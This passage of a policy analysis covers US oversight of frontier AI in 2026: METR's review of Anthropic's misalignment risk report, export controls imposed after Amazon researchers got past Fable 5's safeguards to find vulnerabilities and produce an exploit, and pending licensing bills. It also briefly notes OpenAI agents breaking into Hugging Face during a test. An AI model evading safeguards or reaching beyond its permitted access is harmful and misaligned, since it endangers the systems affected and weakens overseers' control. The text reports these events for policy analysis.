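Removing the conflict of interest would not by itself make an assessment conclusive. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, showed this in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of misalignment in its models causing catastrophic harm was low. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. METR examined the evidence for the claim, including some that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report.

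METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk.

The reason a risk is low matters as much as the conclusion that it is low. If safeguards keep the risk low, a more capable model with the same safeguards might also be safe, but a conclusion that depends on the model's limited capability no longer holds once capability improves, possibly with the next release. A certificate stating only that the risk was "acceptable" in July would not have shown which reason applied. This is also an argument for the FRONTIER Act's rule that an IVO must report within seven days when a new capability overturns an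 earlier finding.

The review also shows that an outsider with access can learn things that a reader of the public report cannot. The unpublished examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR couldn't establish that the models had no harmful aims. A better contract or a stricter licence would not have helped much, because no available test can rule this out. This is a problem for the FRONTIER Act, which lets the Under Secretary license an IVO only if its plan is adequate "to ensure" that the models it assesses have acceptable safeguards. If officials read those words strictly, perhaps no applicant would qualify today, and very large developers would have no IVO to hire. Under a loose reading, IVOs would certify more than their evidence supports. It would be more honest to let an IVO report how confident it is and what evidence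 would change its conclusion, which is roughly what METR did.

METR is only one reviewer, and this was one section of one company's report. Anthropic also took part voluntarily. Companies with weaker evidence have less reason to invite outside reviewers, so voluntary reviews probably make the industry look better than it is. This is a good argument for making reviews compulsory even while the tests remain imperfect.

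### The White House accord

The federal government has so far relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after a meeting with President Trump. Later reports list SpaceX instead of xAI, which SpaceX had acquired in February. Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list. The accord's four points include internal controls to monitor models' capabilities and alignment, staff with enough authority to stop models from breaking into other systems, outside audits, and an independent board committee to review progress.

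Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) carries a report by the news outlet Semafor that also calls the agreement nonbinding.

The September text had no dates, but on 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists them, based on a White House statement.

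| Due by | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say publicly which technical safety controls it will introduce and when |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance |

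A company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract, and Stan notes that there is no deadline for finishing an audit. Oddly, the auditor deadline falls a month before the deadline for the minimum standards the auditors would presumably audit. This could help if the companies let the auditors comment on the standards in January. But each company could equally write standards it already meets and then pay an auditor to confirm that it does. The published commitments neither require auditors to be licensed nor ban financial ties, while the FRONTIER Act would do both in some form.

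A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty under the accord. The president could criticise it publicly, which may matter to companies that want government contracts. In principle, the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against deceptive claims by businesses, could pursue a company that advertised an outside audit it never had. Duball observes that Trump did not name the commission when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of the models.

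State law could give the promises more force than the White House has given them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and it penalises developers that break their frameworks. A company can choose whether to commit in its framework to a yearly external audit of its controls, but if it does, California's attorney general can hold it to that commitment.

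## Government permission before a model is released

An auditor or verifier can criticise a frontier developer's safety plan, but the developer usually still decides when to release its model. In June 2026 the US government intervened twice, first cutting off access to Anthropic's newest models and then asking OpenAI to hold back a launch. No American statute generally requires permission to release an AI model, so critics call this "de facto licensing". Several bills would give the government a formal power to block a model.

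### What counts as licensing

Under a full licensing system, an activity is unlawful until a public authority permits it. Anyone who wants to carry out the activity must seek permission, which the authority grants under stated criteria and can refuse, and going ahead without permission carries a penalty.

A company that makes software for reading medical scans must apply to the FDA before selling it. The FDA usually requires the software to be substantially equivalent to an existing device, and it can refuse the application. A company that sells the software anyway risks seizure of its stock, a court order or prosecution.

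Unless the government states its criteria for granting permission, a developer can't design a model to meet them, and a judge can't easily tell whether officials refused because of the risk or because they disliked the company.

A rule can burden developers heavily without requiring them to get a licence. For example, if a law made developers notify an agency and wait 60 days before each release, they would lose two months of sales, but they could release the model on day 61 even if the agency objected.

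### Licensing proposals before 2026

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI projects above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed an independent body to license developers of advanced general-purpose models. Congress acted on neither idea. In May 2025, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

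California's S.B. 1047 got further, but it would not have required developers to get a license. It would have barred them from releasing a very large model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties, and let the attorney general sue violators. Developers would have judged the risk themselves and sent the attorney general a statement of compliance up to 30 days after release. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous.

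### Executive Order 14409

President Trump planned to sign an order on frontier models on 21 May 2026 but pulled back over concerns about American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note to clients. The planned order had a 90-day review period. The order Trump signed on 2 June cut it to 30 days, according to Ferren and Nguyen's *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight*, a pair of commentaries from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank.

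*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) sets up a voluntary process. The Treasury and the security agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model can then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. A trusted partner such as a power company could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in its own software before attackers get access to it.

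Crowell & Moring counts the 30 days back from public release, but under the order they run back from the release to trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. If partners received a model on 1 March and the public on 15 March, government access could begin on 30 January, 44 days before the public launch.

The tests cover only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but is bad at hacking would not be a covered model. Even for hacking, the threshold is hard to set. Nguyen warns that a model can seem unremarkable when tested in isolation and become a powerful tool once somebody builds it into an automated system with access to real networks.

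The order gives officials no power to stop a release and sets no penalty for a developer that refuses access. It also says that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This is the administration's clearest denial that it has introduced licensing, but it covers only that section of the order, not the powers that agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

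### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

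After the government learned of Amazon's report, the Commerce Department used an export control on 12 June to bar Anthropic from giving either model to any foreign national. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the ban applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and the German broadcaster DW reported that it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including users in the United States.

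On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" and that exporting the models no longer required a licence, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He cited the department's evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that technology ends up with the wrong people. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick also gave another explanation, that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, but other developers cannot learn from either explanation how to avoid a similar letter.

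By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The company promised to give the government earlier access to its models and their safeguards, to notify officials of serious bypasses, and to provide staff and computing power for government testing. It is unclear whether Commerce made these promises a condition of lifting the controls.

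The government and Anthropic disagree about whether the controls were justified. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerabilities (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic says that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, a determined attacker could still have used other models to get everything in Amazon's report.

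Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion and ran the comparison itself. But it also says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic reports CAISI's view accurately, the Commerce Department's own testers considered the safeguards strong that were in place when the department shut the models down.

Anthropic would have had few ways to fight the letter in court, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such decisions from the usual court review of federal agencies. It could mainly have claimed that the department violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers. Ignoring the letter would have risked the penalties for wilful violations, which are fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

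### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. It had planned a general launch but, at the government's request, gave the model only to a small group of partners it had told officials about. Altman called this "bad news" on social media. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article by Gao (2026) in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that officials approved access case by case. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

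Meanwhile, officials were writing the voluntary framework that the June order had called for by 1 August. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that on 3 August the White House said the framework was finished but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The next day, more than ten companies went to the White House to review it. Gao writes that participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details, so the framework may not have been finished.

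The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News, and on 13 October, when Conner (2026) published *The Many Open Questions* in the legal journal Lawfare. The White House does not appear to have released it by early December. Outsiders therefore don't know which models it covers or what happens when a model does badly on a test.

Keeping the tests secret is defensible, because publishing a list of hacking exercises would help developers train for them and might help attackers. Keeping the procedure secret is harder to defend, because the deadlines, the grounds for asking a company to delay and the name of the responsible official reveal nothing about how to attack a computer. A coalition of groups from the left and right has called for publication, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Stan argues that the big companies gain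 from having read the rules. A start-up that hasn't seen them can't plan for a review and may not know that it needs one.

For now, the framework also leaves out open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Officials told companies this at the August meeting, according to Gao. The exclusion seems backwards from a security point of view. A test before release is worth more for an open-weight model because nobody can recall it from thousands of private computers, whereas Anthropic could switch off Fable, a closed model, in an evening.

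### The security case for acting early

Even with those gaps, the government has good reasons to seek access before release. A model that finds software vulnerabilities helps both attackers and defenders, and whoever gets it first has an advantage. Ferren describes the order as an attempt to give defenders that head start. Early access may also be the government's best chance to see what a model can do because, as Nguyen points out, only the labs that build new capabilities can see them.

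The head start is useful only if defenders can act on it. Finding a vulnerability is often easier than fixing it everywhere, and school districts and water plants often struggle with much simpler security problems. Ferren also notes that the federal government has cut its own cybersecurity workforce. If 100 water plants learn of a fault 30 days before a model's release and 60 repair it in time, the other 40 are still vulnerable on release day. Meanwhile, competitors may build models with the same abilities. Researchers have already used open-weight systems to reproduce some Mythos-style reasoning about vulnerabilities.

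Cutting off a model that is already public needs a stronger justification, because people have begun to rely on it. Officials who learn of a bypass can't know at first whether it opens up one borderline task or a whole class of attacks. Because a short shutdown of a hosted model is reversible and a large cyberattack may not be, a restriction of two or three days imposed on 12 June could have been prudent even if the bypass later proved minor. The controls lasted 18 days, but checking Anthropic's comparison with other models would presumably have taken much less time. The longer the controls lasted, the more the government needed to explain them publicly.

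### Does this amount to licensing?

The fullest argument that it does is *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Adam Conner, who wrote both this piece and the Lawfare article, accepts that no single step created a licensing system but argues that the steps together did. The four marks help to separate the steps.

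| Mark | Order's voluntary process | Export controls on Fable and Mythos | GPT-5.6 launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to seek permission | None | Yes, before giving access to any foreign national | None known; OpenAI followed a request |
| Stated criteria | Classified threshold for covered models | No published threshold | None published |
| Power to refuse | None in the order | Yes | None stated, though OpenAI waited |
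| Sanction | None in the order | Fines and prison under export law | None stated |

For 18 days, the export controls were literally a licensing system, except that nobody had published the criteria. But they applied to two models from one company, and only after release, which is not enough to show that frontier models in general are subject to licensing.

The first point to establish is that the government decided when a model could reach the public. This is well supported for GPT-5.6. OpenAI said publicly that it had limited the launch at the government's request, and it released the model broadly after the government reportedly approved.

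It is harder to show that OpenAI couldn't have refused. Conner infers that it couldn't because the government had just shut down a competitor's models. Gao reports a similar view from Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who thinks companies have no real room to refuse once the White House considers a model a security risk. The inference is plausible, but even if the request was coercive, OpenAI may also have agreed because it shared the security concern or wanted to keep the government as a customer. When the order came out, Ferren expected the leading labs to cooperate voluntarily, if only to avoid stricter rules later.

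The argument also depends on the practice continuing, because two interventions in one month could have been emergency measures. The evidence on this is thin and mixed. The secret framework suggests that officials wanted a permanent process. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a newsletter article from 4 December (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), still describes approval before release as the administration's current approach. But Duball described US policy at the end of September as self-regulatory, after the companies signed the White House accord. Nobody outside the process can check whether officials have asked another company to wait, or what they would do if it refused.

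Conner adds that the president has done all this without explicit authority from Congress. Congress has not explicitly authorized a general system of approval, but the export controls did rest on a statute. Congress wrote that statute to keep sensitive technology from foreign adversaries, not to decide which products Americans may use.

The term "de facto licensing" fits the export controls well and the GPT-5.6 release fairly well, but there is too little evidence to apply it to every frontier release since. It also suggests more procedural protection than OpenAI had. A company that applies for an ordinary licence can read the criteria, receive a decision with reasons and challenge it, whereas OpenAI received a request and so had no formal decision to appeal.

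The lack of criteria also makes favouritism hard to rule out. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, after the company refused to waive its limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The controls may have been unrelated to that dispute, but the government can't easily prove it without a published test that Fable failed. Five Democratic senators asked the White House in August what standards it used to evaluate models and on what basis it had restricted Anthropic's.

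### What published criteria could look like

Anthropic has begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scoring system for bypasses. The score depends on how much more a bypass lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first question because weaker models could do the same, and low on the second because it didn't unlock a broad range of harmful tasks. A technique that worked on the first attempt, worked for many kinds of attack, and was already circulating online would score high on at least three questions.

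Officials could publish a scoring system like this without revealing any classified test. They would still have to decide what score justifies a shutdown. Someone other than the developer would also have to do the scoring, because otherwise the developer would rate the seriousness of its own faults, much as an EU provider assesses its own hiring software.

### Who could block a model under the bills in Congress

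Conner wants Congress to create a temporary government power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Lawmakers have made many proposals. Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill in July on testing models before deployment, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that combined a duty of care for AI companies with a power to block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

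Three more detailed proposals were under discussion in early December: a revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a draft SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors had published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October.

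These proposals differ most in who has to convince whom. A federal agency's decision normally takes effect first, and the company can then sue. The court usually asks whether the agency acted reasonably and within its powers, and gives weight to its technical findings. Under Anthropic's draft, the court case would come before the decision took effect.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | What they would have to find | Who would normally have to go to court |
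|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | An imminent catastrophic risk, in the July version | Developer, after the order |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Nothing; release is unlawful without approval | Developer, after a refusal |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Secretary of Commerce | That the model appears unacceptably dangerous | Developer, after the order |
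| Anthropic's draft | Federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | An imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Department, before any order |

Hashim and colleagues describe **MONITOR** as the only full licensing system of the four. The regulator would rely on tests by IVOs. A model would stay off the market until the regulator approved it, so delay would cost the developer money even if the regulator had no objection. The regulator would need enough staff to decide quickly, or its backlog would in effect pause releases.

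Under FRONTIER, developers could release models without government permission, and the revised bill contains no binding federal safety standards. The government would intervene only when it saw a sufficiently serious danger. This arrangement is the least burdensome for safe models, but it depends on officials learning of the danger in time.

Under **SAFE AI**, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before deployment, even internal deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards. According to Hashim and colleagues, most of these provisions would take effect only after 18 months, while the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. The Secretary could therefore halt a model before the standards for judging it were in force. This power would give the June controls a clearer legal basis but would not fix their main fault,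 the lack of published criteria.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court with a detailed case separate from any outside evaluator's findings. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that the draft would require a finding of an imminent catastrophic risk.

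The draft also tells the court to consider the harm that a block would cause to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A judge would surely hear about that harm anyway, because it would be the government's whole case, but the developer's lawyers could still cite the uneven wording.

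Proof is a greater obstacle than delay in going to court, since a federal judge can issue a temporary order within days or even hours. When nobody can measure a risk well, the side with the burden of proof usually loses. For example, METR reviewed Anthropic's evidence and found it too weak to rule out misalignment. That evidence might not be enough to release a model if the law required the developer to show that it was safe, and it would fall far short of what the government would need to stop the release if the law required the government to show that the model was dangerous.

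### The June dispute under each proposal

The four proposals would probably have treated Amazon's discovery differently.

Under the MONITOR Act, Anthropic would have needed approval before 9 June. That might not have prevented the dispute, because Amazon's report led to the controls only after release. Testers may well approve a model and somebody else may find a weakness in it three days later. A licensing law therefore needs a power to suspend approval, which raises the same questions about criteria and appeals as the export controls did.

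The FRONTIER Act's test would have been hard to meet. The July text, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". The threatened harm must also be on the scale that California's SB 53 calls catastrophic, such as more than 50 deaths in one incident. Several software vulnerabilities and one demonstration of an exploit would hardly meet that test, unless officials had evidence that the bypass allowed much more than this.

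It's unclear whether that text supports Anthropic's main defence, that other models could do the same. Help with a cyber weapon counts as a catastrophic risk only if the help isn't publicly available, which favours Anthropic. But a separate exception covers information only if people can already get it from a source other than an AI model. A court would have to decide whether help from a competitor's chatbot counts as publicly available.

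The SAFE AI draft would have given the Commerce Secretary the most freedom, because "unacceptably dangerous" can cover a risk that is serious but not imminent. Under that draft, the June order could have been issued in much the same form, openly as a safety measure and without relying on users' nationality.

Under Anthropic's draft, the department would probably have lost in court or not tried. It would have had to convince a judge that a bypass exposing only what older models could already do was an imminent catastrophe, and the judge would have weighed the disruption to every Fable user. Hashim sees the draft as a company's attempt to protect itself after the government targeted it. That seems a fair reading of the court procedure, but a rule designed to guard against unjustified shutdowns would apply equally when a shutdown was justified.

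After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the draft's language on state law and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other objections.

### Amodei's proposals

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a tougher approach in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He calls for compulsory risk assessments and outside testing, and for evaluators inside the labs. Under his plan, the government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

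If a government can block a model's release but not its training, the developer can still use the model internally, where it can also do harm, as happened when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Power over training could prevent the model from being built. Of the three bills, the SAFE AI draft comes closest to Amodei's approach. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capability and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

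Blocking a training run is also harder to justify with evidence. Officials can test a finished model, but before training they have only a forecast of its abilities. If the forecast is too cautious, the developer could lose months of work and the public could lose a useful model, and nobody would find out that the forecast was wrong. The waiting period avoids part of this problem because it gives evaluators time to examine a finished model. On its own it is not a licence, since the company can proceed when the period ends.

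*AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. Large developers can absorb the cost of evaluators and delays more easily than small ones. But a power to block frontier training would first affect the few companies able to do such training, including Anthropic. The charge seems to fit the White House's own framework better, because the large companies have read its rules and their smaller competitors have not.

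Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei wants the law to require a wait at least about four times as long.

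## The arguments for strict rules and for flexible ones

In debates over AI rules, "strict" and "flexible" can refer to at least three choices: whether to check a system before release or make its developer pay for harm afterward, whether to write detailed rules or general aims, and whether to give everyone the same duties or increase the duties with the risk. A law can be strict in one of these ways and flexible in the others.

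| Rule | Before release or after harm | Detailed or general | Same for all or scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's three-hour reminder for minors | Lawsuits after harm | Detailed | Same for all operators |
| FDA clearance of a scan reader | Approval before sale | Mostly general | Scaled by device class |
| AI Act's Article 9 on risk management | Provider's own check before sale | General | High-risk systems only |
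| FRONTIER Act's outside checks | Repeated checks, no permission needed | General | Scaled by developer's size |

Someone who dislikes rigid rules can therefore still support approval before sale. Scaling duties to risk is difficult because lawmakers can't measure risk directly and instead use substitutes such as computing power, revenue or a list of uses.

### When lawsuits are enough

Shavell's standard economic analysis, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; published in a law journal in 1984), identified four conditions that determine whether prior checks or later liability works better.

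| Condition | Favours liability | Favours regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The company knows more about the risk than the authority | The authority knows more |
| Ability to pay | The company can pay for all the harm | The harm could exceed its assets |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Victims will probably sue | Victims may never sue |
| Administrative cost | Checking everyone would be expensive | Court cases would be expensive |

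The maker of an ordinary AI product usually knows it best, which mostly favours liability, because the threat of damages gives the maker a reason to use that knowledge to find the cheapest effective control. But this argument holds only if the company understands its own risk, and METR's review of Anthropic suggests that nobody fully understands the risk of frontier models. Governments may also know more than companies about a few dangers, such as the hacking methods of foreign states.

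Whether a company could pay depends on how large it is and how much harm it causes. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which frontier developers could survive a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere would probably have gone bankrupt and left victims with partial compensation. OpenAI and Anthropic might have raised the money from investors, if the investors didn't panic. These judgements are based on the companies' finances in 2025, which change quickly. The harm could also exceed $20 billion, and no developer could pay for a catastrophe that cost $10 trillion.

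Many AI harms would never lead to a lawsuit. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) lists this among the main scholarly arguments for prior regulation, because people may not notice the harm or may be unable to measure it. The women rejected by the biased hiring software are an example. A patient with a missed tumour is more likely to find out, but still has to prove that the software was at fault.

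The EU has made that proof easier. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Under it, courts can order companies to disclose evidence and, in some complex cases, can presume that a product was defective. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination, so it won't help the rejected applicant. The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which lawmakers never adopted.

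Liability has an advantage over regulation in administrative cost. Shavell (2012) points out that a court examines a company's conduct only if harm occurs, whereas a regulator has to check companies whether or not they cause harm. Courts can therefore examine each case in more detail. The cost advantage matters most for products that are numerous and mostly harmless, such as CV readers.

For each system discussed so far, some of the four conditions favor liability and others favor regulation. Shavell concluded that liability suits the typical accident between private parties, while significant hazards to health or the environment need direct regulation. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), found that using both is generally best, because regulators know too little about individual risks and liability deters too little when companies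 may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay.

### A worked example

Suppose a company with €50 million in assets sells AI software that helps run a power network. The software has a 1% chance of causing a blackout that would cost €500 million. A control that costs €2 million would cut this chance to 0.2%.

| | Without the control | With the control | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to everyone | €5 million | €1 million | €4 million |
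| Company's expected damages, capped by its assets | €0.5 million | €0.1 million | €0.4 million |

The control is worth buying because it prevents €4 million in expected harm for €2 million. But it reduces the company's own expected liability by only €0.4 million, so the threat of a lawsuit isn't enough reason for the company to buy it. The company would need at least €250 million in assets for the control to pay for itself. Even a company that could pay the full €500 million would skip the control if it expected victims to recover their losses less than half the time.

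A law could require the control. The company saves €1.6 million by ignoring that law, so the expected fine must exceed that amount. If inspectors catch one violation in ten, the fine must exceed €16 million.

Alternatively, a regulator could refuse to approve the software until the control is in place. This stops companies from ignoring the rule, but it delays the software's release. If the software brings benefits worth €1 million a month, a two-month delay cancels the control's net gain of €2 million. Even a one-month delay is worthwhile only if more than half of companies would otherwise skip the control, because the companies that would have installed it anyway have to wait too.

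Compulsory insurance is another way to fix the problem of limited assets. If the company had to insure the full €500 million, an insurer that knew about the control could charge €4 million less for a system that had it, and the company would then buy the control. Trout found that existing policies almost certainly exclude failures of critical infrastructure, so the blackout would be uninsured. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, proposes a narrow mandate for catastrophic risks, with a specialised insurer covering a few major developers. However, insurance can make a company more careless, and Trout acknowledges that insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers.

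The sums are easy because the inputs are invented. For a real system, the company's assets are usually known and the cost of a control can be estimated. But the chance of a rare accident, how much the control reduces that chance, and the size of the harm are often close to guesses. The benefits lost through delay are also uncertain, especially when a competitor's product could provide most of them. The conclusion is very sensitive to the chance of an accident, even if the control always removes four-fifths of the risk.

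| Chance of a blackout without the control | Expected harm prevented | Net gain after paying €2 million | Longest worthwhile delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | €0.4 million | Loss of €1.6 million | None |
| 1% | €4 million | €2 million | 2 months |
| 5% | €20 million | €18 million | 18 months |

Two honest experts could disagree by this much about a new system, so one would consider the approval procedure wasteful and the other too short.

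### What the controls cost

The evidence on costs is only slightly better than the evidence on risks. According to Niestadt, the Commission estimated the maximum cost for a company at €10,000 in its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, and later said that several of its estimates could be too low.

Critics had produced far higher figures within months. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank often critical of technology regulation, estimated in July 2021 that a small company with one high-risk system could pay up to €400,000 to comply, and that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Much of the gap came from the quality management system. A study for the Commission had estimated that setting up a new one would cost €193,000 to €330,000, and running it about €71,000 a year. Researchers at CEPS, a Brussels think tank that had worked on the study, replied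 that many companies already had such a system and that the highest figures applied only to those starting from nothing.

Both sides may be right about different companies. A maker of medical devices already needs a quality management system under medical device law, while a start-up selling its first hiring tool probably has none. The estimates also predate the Act's final text, and nobody has observed the real costs because the high-risk duties haven't started.

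The Commission produced new figures when it proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, projecting savings of €297.2 million to €433.2 million. Niestadt breaks down a similar annual total.

| Proposed change | Estimated saving for businesses |
|---|---|
| Ending companies' duty to ensure that staff understand AI | €222.75 million |
| Later dates for the high-risk rules | €68 million to €204 million |
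| Extending small companies' privileges to small mid-caps | €2.5 million |

The largest saving thus came from a training duty and had little to do with the seven controls on high-risk systems. The second largest came from postponing those controls, which spares companies the expense until the controls apply. Neither figure accounts for the harm that the training or controls might have prevented. The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment because it considered the changes technical. Parliament and the Council then changed the proposal, so the savings from the adopted law will differ. For instance, they kept the registration of exempt systems, which the Commission had wanted to drop.

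The Commission's proposal also attributes some of the burden to missing standards and guidance, because companies pay more to work out how to comply without them. Small businesses that answered the consultation mostly asked for guidance and simpler procedures, not changes to the law. A company without a legal department can spend less on complying with a detailed rule than with a general aim.

### Regulatory sandboxes

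Supporters of flexibility often recommend sandboxes, in which companies test a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. This should reduce uncertainty for both sides, because the company gets advice on the rules and the regulator sees the technology before it is widespread. Britain's financial regulator opened the first sandbox for financial technology in 2016 and modeled it on clinical trials. About 70% of EU member states had one by 2024.

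Despite this popularity, Ahern found little empirical research on whether sandboxes work. Studies link sandboxes to higher venture investment in financial technology, but this could be because investors value the lower legal risk or because countries open sandboxes when their technology sector is already growing. Policymakers report mixed results on competition. Sandboxes take a lot of staff time and help only the companies they admit, so a general advice service might reach far more small firms sooner.

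The AI Act's sandboxes offer less than some financial sandboxes, because they can't relax the Act's requirements. A participant that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith is safe from administrative fines, but remains liable for any harm it causes. This may not attract many companies, since participation is voluntary and some will worry about showing confidential work to a future inspector.

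A sandbox can produce good evidence about frequent faults. A trial with a few thousand applicants would probably reveal the hiring software's bias. A short trial of the power-network software would almost certainly end without a blackout, whether the chance of one over the product's life was 0.1% or 5%, so it would provide little evidence of which figure was right.

### The case for strict rules

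The argument for prior control is strongest when harm can't be undone. Current and former OpenAI employees have warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. If that happened, there might be no functioning court to award damages or company to pay them. The argument also applies, on a smaller scale, to open-weight models, because their developers can't recall them.

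Delaying approval can also cause irreversible harm, as when a patient dies because an accurate AI system for reading scans is still awaiting approval. Irreversibility alone therefore doesn't determine how long a regulator should wait. The argument from irreversibility is strongest for models whose worst plausible failure would do much more harm than delaying them could, and it still depends on some evidence that the failure is plausible.

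Hidden information is a more everyday reason for strict rules. *Generative AI as Digital Media* summarises work by the legal scholars Matthew Scherer and Margot Kaminski, who argue that regulating in advance gives society a say in how companies design AI systems and can prevent harm instead of compensating for it. This argument is persuasive for hiring software if somebody competent reads the test results, but New York City's experience with bias audits shows that this is not guaranteed.

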